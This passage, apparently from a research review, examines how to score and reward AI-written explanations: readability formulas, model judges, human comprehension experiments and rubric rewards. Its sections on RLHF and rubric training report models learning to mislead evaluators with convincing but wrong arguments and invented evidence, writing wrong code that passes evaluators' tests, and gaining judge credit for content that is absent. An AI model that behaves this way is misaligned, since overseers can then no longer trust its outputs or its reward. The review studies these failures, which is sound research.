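Language models easily beat the formulas at predicting ratings, but not at predicting eye movements. This is partly because most rating studies compare texts on different subjects, and a judge can recognise that a passage about protein folding is harder than one about boiling eggs. In the eye-tracking study, both versions of a paragraph had the same subject, so this ability didn't help. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared different texts instead, the correlations rose for most methods, especially the traditional formulas.

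The studies also define success differently. Suppose a formula rates every simplified paragraph about two grade levels below the original, with small random variations. It identifies the easier version every time, but the size of the drop has no correlation with how much effort the simplification saves. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tested formulas on news articles from the same language-teaching website that supplied the eye-tracking texts. Flesch-Kincaid had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the three levels the website's editors had assigned. So a formula can recover an editor's intended level fairly well and still be a poor guide to how much readers benefit.

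Sometimes the agreement comes from the way people made the texts. On Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten for different school grades, average sentence length had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the grade. Shortening sentences was one of the rewriters' main techniques, as Thieffry and Martinc point out, so the correlation largely reflects how the articles were rewritten.

For training, the most important comparisons are between explanations of the same subject, because each batch contains explanations of the same question. A judge that gave every explanation of protein folding 3 out of 10 and every explanation of boiling eggs 8 out of 10 might agree well with readers across a large collection of topics, but it would provide no training signal, because every explanation in a batch would get the same score. Real judges can come close to this. One judge that Belem and colleagues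 tested could score from 0 to 100, but 81% of its scores on the school science explanations were one of just three values.

### Model judges of explanations

Much of this evidence concerns summaries and news, but researchers have also tested model judges on explanations. Brassard (2025), in *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*, collected ratings from five people for each of 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions. The judges' ratings correlated highly with the majority votes, and their agreement was within the range found among the human raters. However, the judges were too sensitive to changes in the prompt, and they reacted more strongly than people to some differences between explanations and less strongly to others.

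In *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), a model judge rated charts and texts explaining the predictions of machine-learning systems. It rated each explanation from the viewpoint of four kinds of reader, including a manager and an ordinary user, on qualities such as clarity and perceived simplicity. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings.

A correlation of that size says surprisingly little about understanding. Suppose that a judge correlates at 0.7 with ratings, and that ratings correlate at 0.5 with how well readers understood. The correlation between the judge and understanding must then lie within

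0.7 × 0.5 ± √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.5²)]

which is anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. The judge might share the part of the ratings that reflects understanding, or it might share the part that doesn't. Only a study that tests readers can tell these apart, and when Soós and colleagues did so for science news, they found only a weak link between judge ratings and what people had learned.

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, compared explanation scores with success at fixing bugs. They had language models explain 12 software bugs, using many combinations of background information, and scored the explanations on six yes-or-no criteria. A judge assessed some criteria, such as whether the explanation identified the right problem, and they used simple counts for the others. The models then tried to fix the bugs. Explanations in the highest-scoring quarter were associated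 with more successful repairs, and those in the lowest quarter sometimes did worse than no explanation.

This is encouraging, but a bug that is easy to explain is probably also easy to fix, which could account for part of the association. In each run, the same model wrote the explanations, judged them and attempted the repairs, so an explanation that suited that model might not suit a programmer. One of the six criteria is a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12 or below, and changing semicolons to full stops would be enough to move the kidney explanation from failing it to passing.

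### Prompts and reasoning

The way researchers ask for a score can decide whether a judge beats a formula. Grossman and Chen tried ten open models on 14 datasets in six languages. With an earlier prompting method, the models beat the best formula on only six of the datasets. Grossman and Chen then made two changes. They told the model to use the same scale as the human raters, with definitions of the levels where these existed. They also replaced the single number that the model would have written with an average over all the numbers it might have written. If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the result is

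0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

instead of 4. The new method outperformed the earlier one on 13 of the 14 datasets.

This kind of averaging would also help with training, because it separates explanations that would otherwise tie. But the separation may not reflect quality, because a slight preference for long texts could also break a tie.

Grossman and Chen got their best results by combining the judge's score with a formula's, using the judge's stated confidence to set the weights. The combination beat the formulas alone on all 14 datasets. It is less attractive as a reward because the formula always keeps at least a tenth of the weight, so a policy could still raise its score by splitting sentences.

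Thieffry and Martinc tested whether writing out reasoning before answering makes language models better judges of readability, using five open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. When models trained to reason did so before scoring, their rank correlation rose by 0.14 on average. Asking other models to explain their scores before giving them added less than 0.01. Giving a judge one sample text for each level also helped, mainly when it scored without reasoning, but further samples did little to improve its ranking.

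Thieffry and Martinc then ran the best combination, a small reasoning model with one example per level, on the full collections.

| Collection | Reasoning judge | Best traditional measure |
|---|---|---|
| News rewritten for school grades (Newsela) | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| News for language learners | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| English texts for ages 7 to 16 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Slovenian school textbooks | 0.75 | 0.44 |

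On the three English collections, the best traditional measure was average sentence length. The judge did worse than it on both collections of rewritten news and better on the other two, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a better score than a simple count. The largest models available in late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in this study and may do better.

The judge was also unstable. Thieffry and Martinc had it score the same 567 news articles twice, with settings meant to remove randomness but with different hardware and memory limits. The two runs disagreed on 11% of the articles without examples and on 23% with examples, where the correlation with the editors' levels also changed by 0.12. If such changes are random, they would mostly slow training down, but they make it hard to compare two judges, because the judges may differ less than two runs of the same judge.

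### When people and models both prefer longer explanations

Agreement between people and models is least reassuring when both make the same mistake. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a film. They varied the information about the user and the recommendation system that they gave to the model writing the explanations. Fourteen language models then rated the explanations on six qualities, including satisfaction and how well each explanation helped with understanding the recommendation. In a separate study, 216 people rated 100 of the explanations.

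People and models both gave higher ratings to longer explanations, with rank correlations between rating and word count of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Both also gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read according to the Flesch Reading Ease formula, with correlations of −0.31 for people and −0.53 for models. Training a policy on Reading Ease would therefore push it in nearly the opposite direction from training it on these ratings.

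Preferring a longer explanation can be reasonable, because it may contain more useful information. The shortest explanations in this study, which averaged about one sentence, got the lowest ratings from both people and models, and some may have been too brief. But usefulness can't fully explain the preference, because people gave their highest average rating to a group of explanations written by a language model that had no information about the user's tastes or the path that led to the recommendation. The model could only invent reasons, and Wardatzky and colleagues concluded that neither people nor models reliably detect this.

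A shared preference also inflates the agreement between people and judges. If length were the only influence the two sets of ratings shared, they would correlate at roughly 0.46 × 0.51, or 0.23, and someone validating a judge on these explanations would count that as evidence in its favour. The simplest remedy is to compare explanations of similar length or adjust for length when measuring agreement, though neither corrects for a preference for made-up claims stated confidently.

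### How disagreement among raters limits the correlation

Even a perfect measure can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. If the errors are random and independent, the correlation that researchers observe is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_measure × R_ratings)

where r_true is the correlation they would find without noise. Each R is a reliability, the share of the variation in the scores that isn't noise. Psychologists call this effect attenuation.

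In the film study, agreement between people ranged from only 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the type of explanation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat the higher figure, 0.111 before rounding, as the reliability of one person's ratings, a noiseless measure of exactly what the raters had in common would correlate at only √0.111, or 0.33, with any one person's ratings.

Averaging the ratings of k people raises their reliability to

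kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

About 17 people rated each film explanation, which brings the reliability to 0.68 and the highest possible correlation to 0.82. With the lower level of agreement, the limit is 0.66. A correlation of 0.56 would be mediocre under the first limit but close to the best possible under the second, so a study that reports agreement with people should also report how well they agreed with one another.

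Noise in the ratings doesn't explain why the formulas do worse than language models, because it puts the same limit on every measure tested on those ratings. Suppose the ratings of plain-language summaries were so unreliable that no measure could exceed 0.66. Correcting for this would raise the best language model from 0.56 to 0.85, but Flesch-Kincaid only from 0.16 to 0.24.

The correction also doesn't remove biases that raters share. If all the raters prefer longer explanations, that preference counts as agreement, which makes the ratings more reliable and raises the limit. A measure could then reach the limit by predicting the raters' preference for length.

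### Texts written to raise the score

Nobody wrote the texts in these studies to raise the score under test, so the correlations can't show whether a score would still agree with readers once a model was trained to raise it. Cachola and colleagues point to earlier work showing that trivial edits can improve readability formula scores without making summaries much more readable. Some researchers have nevertheless built such a formula into a training objective for simplifying medical texts.

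Changing punctuation is less likely to distort a model judge's score than a readability formula's, but model judges may have other weaknesses that ordinary texts rarely expose. Researchers can look for these by making texts longer, more repetitive or more confident without making them more informative, and checking whether the scores rise. This takes little work and is worth doing before training, but it covers only the tricks that the researchers think of, and a policy may learn others.

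## Experiments that test what human readers understood

A comprehension test is the most direct measure of explanation quality, because it checks whether readers can answer questions about what they have read. Ideally, researchers would check every other measure against it. But comprehension tests have errors too, and their results depend on who reads the text, which questions they are asked, and when.

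### How to design a comprehension test

A good experiment assigns readers at random to different versions of a text. If readers chose for themselves, those who picked the more detailed version might already know more about the subject, and their better answers would reveal little about the text. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance before they read, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference in results chance alone would produce. Some experiments show each person only one version. In a crossover experiment, each person reads one version of one text and the other version of a different text, so differences between people largely cancel out.

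Asking questions both before and after reading separates what people learned from what they already knew. Soós and colleagues did this with science news. For a reader who answers 0.4 of the questions correctly before reading and 0.7 afterwards, the normalized gain, or share of the possible improvement, is

g = (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

A reader who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 also has a g of 0.5, with a third of the first reader's raw improvement. The measure works poorly for people who start near the top. Someone who drops from 0.9 to 0.8, perhaps through one careless answer, has a g of −1. Averaging that with the first reader's 0.5 gives −0.25, although the two readers' average score rose from 0.65 to 0.75. Calculating g from the average scores instead gives 0.29.

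Readers who answer questions before reading also learn what to look for. If researchers randomly assign readers to versions, they can skip those questions and compare only the scores after reading. This shows which version left readers better informed, but not how much they learned from either one.

Questions test whether people can find the answer if they still have the text, and whether they remember it if they don't. Asking days or weeks later shows what they retain. In the experiments below, people answered all the questions before the session ended, so the results don't show whether any advantage lasted.

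Transfer questions require readers to apply an explanation to a case it doesn't mention. For the kidney explanation in the previous section, a recall question could be what doctors look for in urine, while a transfer question could be what should happen to the protein if a treatment repairs the kidneys. The pension experiment tested transfer because participants had to choose filing ages for new people.

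### Medical summaries that readers rated alike

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared medical summaries written by people with summaries written by GPT-4. They took 50 abstracts of biomedical papers, each with a published plain-language summary, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, using a different prompt for each. One prompt set no particular aim, four each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source), and one asked for all four qualities. The readers were 150 crowd workers in the United States with no medical training or graduate courses in biology, and they gave 1,346 complete responses.

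For each summary, readers answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results, and rated the text. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down what they could remember. The multiple-choice questions were the same for all seven versions. Guo and colleagues had Llama 3 write them instead of GPT-4, which might favour its own texts, and then reviewed them by hand.

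Readers rated GPT-4's summaries about the same as the human ones, but they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. None of GPT-4's versions scored significantly higher than the human summaries on any of five qualities. Only the version written to be informative scored significantly lower on any of them, and that was for background information. The version written to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

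Recall was slightly better for some of GPT-4's versions, though not significantly. The recall score counted words that a reader's answer shared with the summary, so readers could score higher by repeating the text's wording as well as by understanding it.

Three readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, scored all of GPT-4's versions as significantly easier than the human summaries, even though the human summaries were easier to understand. Training a policy on any of these formulas would not have rewarded it for writing more like the human writers.

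Guo and colleagues also tested ten other automatic metrics on the 459 responses that passed checks for attention and speed. Some count words shared with a reference text, while others use a language model to estimate how predictable or coherent the summary is. Only one, QAEval, significantly predicted how well people answered the multiple-choice questions. It writes questions from a reference text and checks whether a question-answering program can find the answers in the summary. But its lead was small. A one-standard-deviation rise in QAEval went with a rise of 0.039 in comprehension, compared with 0.033 for the better of two coherence metrics, which narrowly missed significance.

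Readers' ratings also predicted comprehension, with effects between 0.037 and 0.048, even though the ratings did not separate human summaries from GPT-4's. Both results can hold because a careful or knowledgeable reader may answer more questions correctly and also rate the text more highly. Ratings would then predict comprehension across readers without being a good guide to which text is better.

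### Experiments that favoured AI summaries

In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about AI summaries. He took significance statements, the short summaries for non-specialists that researchers write for *PNAS*, and had GPT-4 write its own versions from the papers' abstracts. In his comprehension experiment, 250 people each read summaries of five papers, randomly assigned to the human or GPT-4 version of each. They answered one multiple-choice question per summary and then summarised the research in their own words. Two language models, given no information about which version each person had read, graded these written answers.

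Readers' written answers were significantly more accurate after they read GPT-4's summaries. Their multiple-choice scores were also higher with GPT-4's summaries, but not significantly. If Markowitz's estimates are log-odds, as is usual for his type of statistical model, they correspond to about 65% correct for GPT-4's versions and 60% for the authors'.

*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of 15 well-known US Supreme Court decisions on 120 people. Legal professionals wrote some of the summaries. GPT-4 wrote the others for a seventh-grade reading level (roughly age 12 or 13), with instructions to define legal terms. People who read GPT-4's summaries identified which side the court had favoured about 80% of the time, an improvement of 11% over those who read the professionals' summaries. They also rated GPT-4's summaries as clearer, so ratings and comprehension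 agreed in this experiment.

| | Guo and colleagues | Markowitz | Ash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biomedical research | Research in many sciences | Court decisions |
| How the researchers chose the texts | At random | Largest difference in common words | Well-known cases |
| Human version | Published lay summary | Authors' significance statement | Summary by legal professionals |
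| Multiple-choice questions | Human version better | No significant difference | AI version better on the outcome, equal on the area of law |
| Written answers | No significant difference | AI version better | Not tested |

The choice of texts probably explains much of the disagreement. Markowitz began with 800 pairs of summaries and used the 20 in which GPT-4's use of common words most exceeded the scientists'. His experiment therefore shows that people understand plainly worded summaries better than especially difficult ones, not that GPT-4 usually writes better summaries than scientists do. Guo and colleagues used a random sample, in which GPT-4's summaries scored better on the readability formulas but didn't contain a larger share of very common words. This fits the evidence from ratings and eye movements that vocabulary affects difficulty more than sentence length does.

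The human writers also had different aims. *PNAS* asks authors to write for scientists outside their field, and the legal summaries scored 30 on Flesch Reading Ease, about university level. The lay summaries in the biomedical study were written for people without medical training, so they were harder to beat.

The grading may also have contributed. In Markowitz's experiment, the written answers were graded by GPT-4, which had written half of the summaries, and by the closely related GPT-4o. A reader who borrowed GPT-4's phrasing might have received a better grade for it. The two graders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

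GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these experiments don't show whether current models write clearer summaries than people. Their more lasting result is that the AI version scored better on the formulas in all three experiments, but readers understood it better in only two.

Averages can also hide differences between readers. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which about 200 people each read summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. People who knew little about the topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest version. People who knew more reported similar experiences with all three, but they skipped more sections of the simplest one, most often the section on the study's limitations. The experiments didn't test comprehension, but the results suggest that an experiment should record how familiar readers are with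 the topic and report results for each level of familiarity.

### Confidence can rise without understanding

People can even feel they understand more when they understand less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught 149 physics students in a crossover design. Students who had a polished lecture on static equilibrium had an active-learning class on fluids, and vice versa. In the active classes, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. In the lectures, they watched the instructor solve the same problems. The handouts and solutions were identical.

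Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a 12-question test after active classes than after lectures, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. In later interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures. Students seem to have mistaken the effort of working things out for a sign that they were learning less. If explanations have the same effect, training a policy on readers' sense of having learned would discourage explanations that make readers think.

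The result may not hold for every audience. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised crossover trial, students felt they learned more from active sessions. Medical students are more advanced, which may help them judge their own learning. The physics experiment offers some support for this: students' sense of how much they had learned correlated more strongly with their test scores among those who began with more knowledge of physics.

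*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studied whether an AI's explanation of its own answer helps people predict how it will answer a related question. Hong and Roth showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question, for example one that replaced "all birds" with "some birds". The participants did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

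With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, chance could easily produce a two-point gain. Part of the rise in confidence may come from considering the same question a second time, which the experiment can't rule out because no group repeated the task without an explanation.

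Participants' comments help explain the result. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question, but not when the second question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that didn't affect the model's answer.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. The explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 30. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the models also read explanations from two other systems. But anyone who relied on these models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

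### Training on human approval

People's approval has nevertheless been the usual source of reward in language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to imitate human judgments and then supplies the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined how RLHF affects people's ability to check a model's outputs, which is one part of explanation quality.

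The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

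| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly any more correct than before. In one case, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

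Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories short. In 86% to 88% of cases, what remained wasn't enough to determine the right answer. The reward model's input didn't include the story, so its score could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether it was right.

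Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general preferences, this time giving the full stories to both the policy and the reward model and using a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer policy but restored the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full stories account for most of the gain in accuracy, while something else about the new setup was enough to prevent the decline.

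They repeated only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so it's unknown whether evaluators would still make more mistakes after the corrected training. The programming result has held up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the space available, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect.

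*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend their design by pointing out that training software commonly shortens inputs and that real people with little time can't check long documents either. This argument is reasonable for some explanations, since a patient who reads a medical answer usually can't compare it with the research behind it. But it means the experiment is evidence about approval from judges who can't check what they approve. When the reward model's input included the story, training on its approval made the answers more accurate.

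### How the questions affect the result

Comprehension tests don't rely on readers' approval, but their results depend heavily on the questions. In the experiment on court decisions, readers of GPT-4's summaries did better when asked which side the court had favoured, but not when asked which area of law the case concerned. With only the question about the area of law, the test would have shown no difference between the two versions. In Hong and Roth's experiment, accuracy with explanations ranged from 40% to 84% depending on how the researchers constructed the second question, and the effect of the explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six. A question about a detail that only one version mentions will favour that version, even if the other is clearer about everything else.

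The question about the area of law was also too easy. People answered it correctly 96% of the time, whichever version they had read. This is a ceiling effect, where scores are so close to the maximum that a better explanation can't raise them much. Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem on a larger scale in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*. They gave 971 first-year students three AI explanations of each short program. Some students got one explanation each of what the program did, the concept behind it and its goal. The others got three general explanations that largely overlapped.

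Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was above 87% in every condition, with no significant differences. The open-ended questions were harder, with 40% to 70% of answers correct. Students given varied explanations scored about eight points higher on these, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A test with only multiple-choice questions would have shown no sign of this possible benefit.

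Guessing hides differences in another way. If readers who don't know an answer choose at random, the share who really know it is

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The question about which side the court had favoured had two options, so guessing would be right half the time. A score of 80% therefore means that 60% of readers knew the answer, and the score of roughly 72% for the professionals' summaries means that about 44% did. Guessing shrank a 16-point difference to 8. This correction for guessing fails if something in the text pushes people towards the wrong option. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people who hadn't seen an explanation predicted only 36% of GPT-4's answers correctly when the second question reversed an assumption of the first, which is worse than guessing.

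The most serious weakness of these tests for training is that an explanation can contain the answers to the expected questions without helping anyone understand the subject. Deslauriers and colleagues guarded against this kind of teaching to the test. One researcher wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives without seeing the lesson materials, and the instructors never saw the tests.

A policy can learn what the questions are usually like without seeing them. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained model's wrong programs often passed tests that the evaluators wrote later. In one example, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the untrained model's program. New questions for every batch would therefore not be enough if they all tested the same kind of fact. Transfer questions are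 harder to exploit because an explanation can't list the answer to every possible new case.

### What a reliable comparison costs

Suppose that readers of one version answer 75% of questions correctly and readers of another answer 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20] / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

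The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired chance of success. The terms in square brackets are the variances of single answers.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Several answers from one person aren't, because some people do better on every question. If each reader answers m questions and the correlation between a reader's answers is ρ, the total must increase by a factor of

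1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five questions per reader and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so each version needs about 1,960 answers from 393 readers. Researchers also need many texts, because a thousand answers about one pair of summaries would be little evidence of how their writers usually perform.

Many published experiments are too small to detect a difference of five percentage points. Guo and colleagues collected about 190 responses for each version, which contained 580 answers. If accuracy was around 75% to 80% and the answers were independent, that was enough to detect a difference of about seven points. Markowitz had about 625 multiple-choice answers for each version. Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% would take about 1,470 per version, though probably slightly fewer in his experiment because each person read both kinds of summary. He found no significant difference in the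 multiple-choice answers, but with so few answers this is weak evidence that the versions were equally good.

Guo and colleagues paid readers a dollar per summary to answer three multiple-choice questions and complete several other tasks. At that rate, and with the same correlation of 0.2, detecting a five-point difference between two versions would cost about $1,000, which is manageable for a single comparison.

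### Why training can use noisier scores

Random errors in the reward largely average out over a training run, so better explanations only need to score higher on average, not in every comparison.

Suppose the policy can write two kinds of explanation, one that enables 80% of readers to answer a question and another that enables 75%. Training compares one explanation of each kind, scoring each by a different reader's answer. The better explanation gets the higher score when its reader is right and the other reader is wrong, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. The worse explanation gets the higher score with a probability of 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%. In the remaining 65% of cases, the scores are equal and the comparison provides no training signal.

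A researcher could conclude almost nothing from one such comparison, but out of 10,000, about 2,000 favour the better kind of explanation and 1,500 the worse kind. The expected lead of 500 is more than eight times its standard deviation of 59, so training will almost certainly move the policy in the right direction overall. This works only if the better explanations share a feature the policy can learn, such as giving the reason for a recommendation instead of repeating it.

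The total number of readings is still large, at least as large as in a published experiment, but each text needs fewer. In the training run described earlier, using one reader per explanation instead of ten would reduce the readings from more than a million to 102,400. With a fixed budget, one reader for each of ten explanations is usually better than ten readers for one, because the policy also sees more varied texts.

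Questions that are too easy waste much of the readers' effort. If a policy writes eight explanations of the same subject and a different reader answers a question about each, all eight readers will be right 10% of the time when average accuracy is 75%, and 66% of the time when it is 95%. Batches in which every reader is right provide no reward signal.

Random guessing also weakens the signal, but it doesn't change which kind of explanation scores higher on average, whereas teaching to the test can. If explanations that list likely answers score five points higher than those that explain, 10,000 noisy comparisons will teach the policy to list answers as reliably as they would teach it to explain if the scores were reversed. To find out whether this has happened, developers have to compare the trained policy with the starting model on transfer questions not used in training. That comparison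 needs as many answers as a published experiment because it has to support a conclusion.

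## Training experiments with text scores and rubrics as the reward

Using human readers to evaluate explanations is too slow and expensive for most training runs, so researchers have tried having a program score the text or a model grade it against a rubric. These rewards usually rise during training. It is harder to tell whether the explanations improve too, because nearly all the checks come from formulas and other models.

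### Rewards calculated from the text

Wang, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, trained a small language model to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. Their reward was

a × (average log frequency of the words) − b × (average words per sentence)

The frequencies come from English Wikipedia, and a and b are positive weights. The trained model lowered the reading level of abstracts by about six US school grades, from postgraduate to high school level. A model trained only to imitate the significance statements in *PNAS* lowered it by about three grades.

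The researchers also tried rewarding a standard formula, the Automated Readability Index, but training was highly unstable, and the rewrites often looked more accessible while keeping many technical terms. As with Flesch-Kincaid, shorter sentences are enough to lower the grade. The original abstracts averaged 25 words per sentence, so splitting every sentence in half would lower the grade by about six without replacing any terms. Their own reward prioritized word frequency, and they found that too much weight on sentence length made training less stable and the rewrites worse.

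The six-grade improvement comes from a formula that uses features much like those in the reward. It shows that the policy learned to change those features, but it doesn't show that readers understood more. Wang, Clark and colleagues did not use human raters in the study, partly because raters cost much more than counting words.

Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, used an even simpler reward to train Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, on medical questions. For an answer with n words, of which u are different, the reward was

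min(n/50, 1) + u/n

plus 0.3 if the answer contained sentence-ending punctuation, and minus 0.3 if it had fewer than five words. On 100 new questions, the average answer grew from 34 to 63 tokens (words or parts of words) and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences. The share of different words rose from 0.42 to 0.55.

The reward does not depend on meaning. The kidney explanation used earlier to illustrate Flesch-Kincaid has 30 words, 27 of them different, so it scores 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.8. The version with the error "healthy kidneys" also scores 1.8. Adding 20 new words on any subject raises the score to 2.24.

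Mishra and colleagues compared the answers to five questions by hand and found the trained model's better organised, with a clearer checklist of stroke symptoms, for example. They saw no loss of accuracy, but did not test the answers with patients or clinicians. Training lasted only about 170 updates of four questions each, so the absence of nonsense is weak evidence of what further training would do. The published numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. Under the reward formula, an answer with the original model's average length and variety would score about 1.4, but the average rewards during training mostly stayed below 0.6.

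Developers can also reward similarity to a reference explanation, which at least makes the score depend on the subject matter. If the kidney explanation is the reference, the wrong version about healthy kidneys shares 29 of its 30 words with it. "A failing kidney leaks protein, which a urine test can detect" is correct but shares only three of its 11 words. A reward based on shared words would strongly favour the wrong explanation. Scores that compare meanings would rate the paraphrase higher, but they may still rate two sentences as nearly identical when a single word makes one of them wrong.

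Training models to match reference texts also passes on the weaknesses of those texts. The *PNAS* statements were less than one grade level easier than their abstracts, and their vocabulary was just as difficult. Models that learned to imitate the statements mostly shortened sentences and kept the technical terms.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric can ask for particular content as well as a particular style. An expert or a language model writes one for each question, with a positive weight w for anything desirable and a negative weight for a fault. A model judge then marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0) in every answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, give the reward as

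R = [Σ⁺ w g + Σ⁻ |w| (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

where Σ⁺ adds up the criteria with positive weights and Σ⁻ those with negative weights. An answer earns points by meeting a desirable criterion or by avoiding a fault, and R always lies between 0 and 1.

Here is a small rubric for the question "Why do doctors test urine for protein?"

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that damaged kidneys let protein into the urine | 5 | Met | Met |
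| Says that finding the damage early allows treatment | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | Not met | Met |

Answer A scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Answer B scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8, so training would favour it despite its false claim. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric gives three points for the additional fact and only two for avoiding an error.

Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection that language models generated. In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics averaged about 26 criteria each. All the weights were positive, so criteria about faults gave credit for avoiding them, as in "contains no medically incorrect statements".

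### When the judge makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

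Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated the share, by weight, that all three held-out judges rejected.

| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit from the weak judge was for things that the held-out judges did not find in the answers. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

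Some of the increase in rejected credits would have occurred even if the policy had not become any better at fooling the judge, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits once real progress slows. But quality also fell on a separate test, HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the policy's answers to 1,000 of these conversations. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then dropped to 27.7%. With the stronger judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

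The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 of the judges' mistakes into three kinds. One rubric criterion illustrates all three. It requires the answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

- Partial credit (36% of mistakes): the judge accepts an answer that meets only part of the criterion, such as one that describes the increase but leaves out the dilution.
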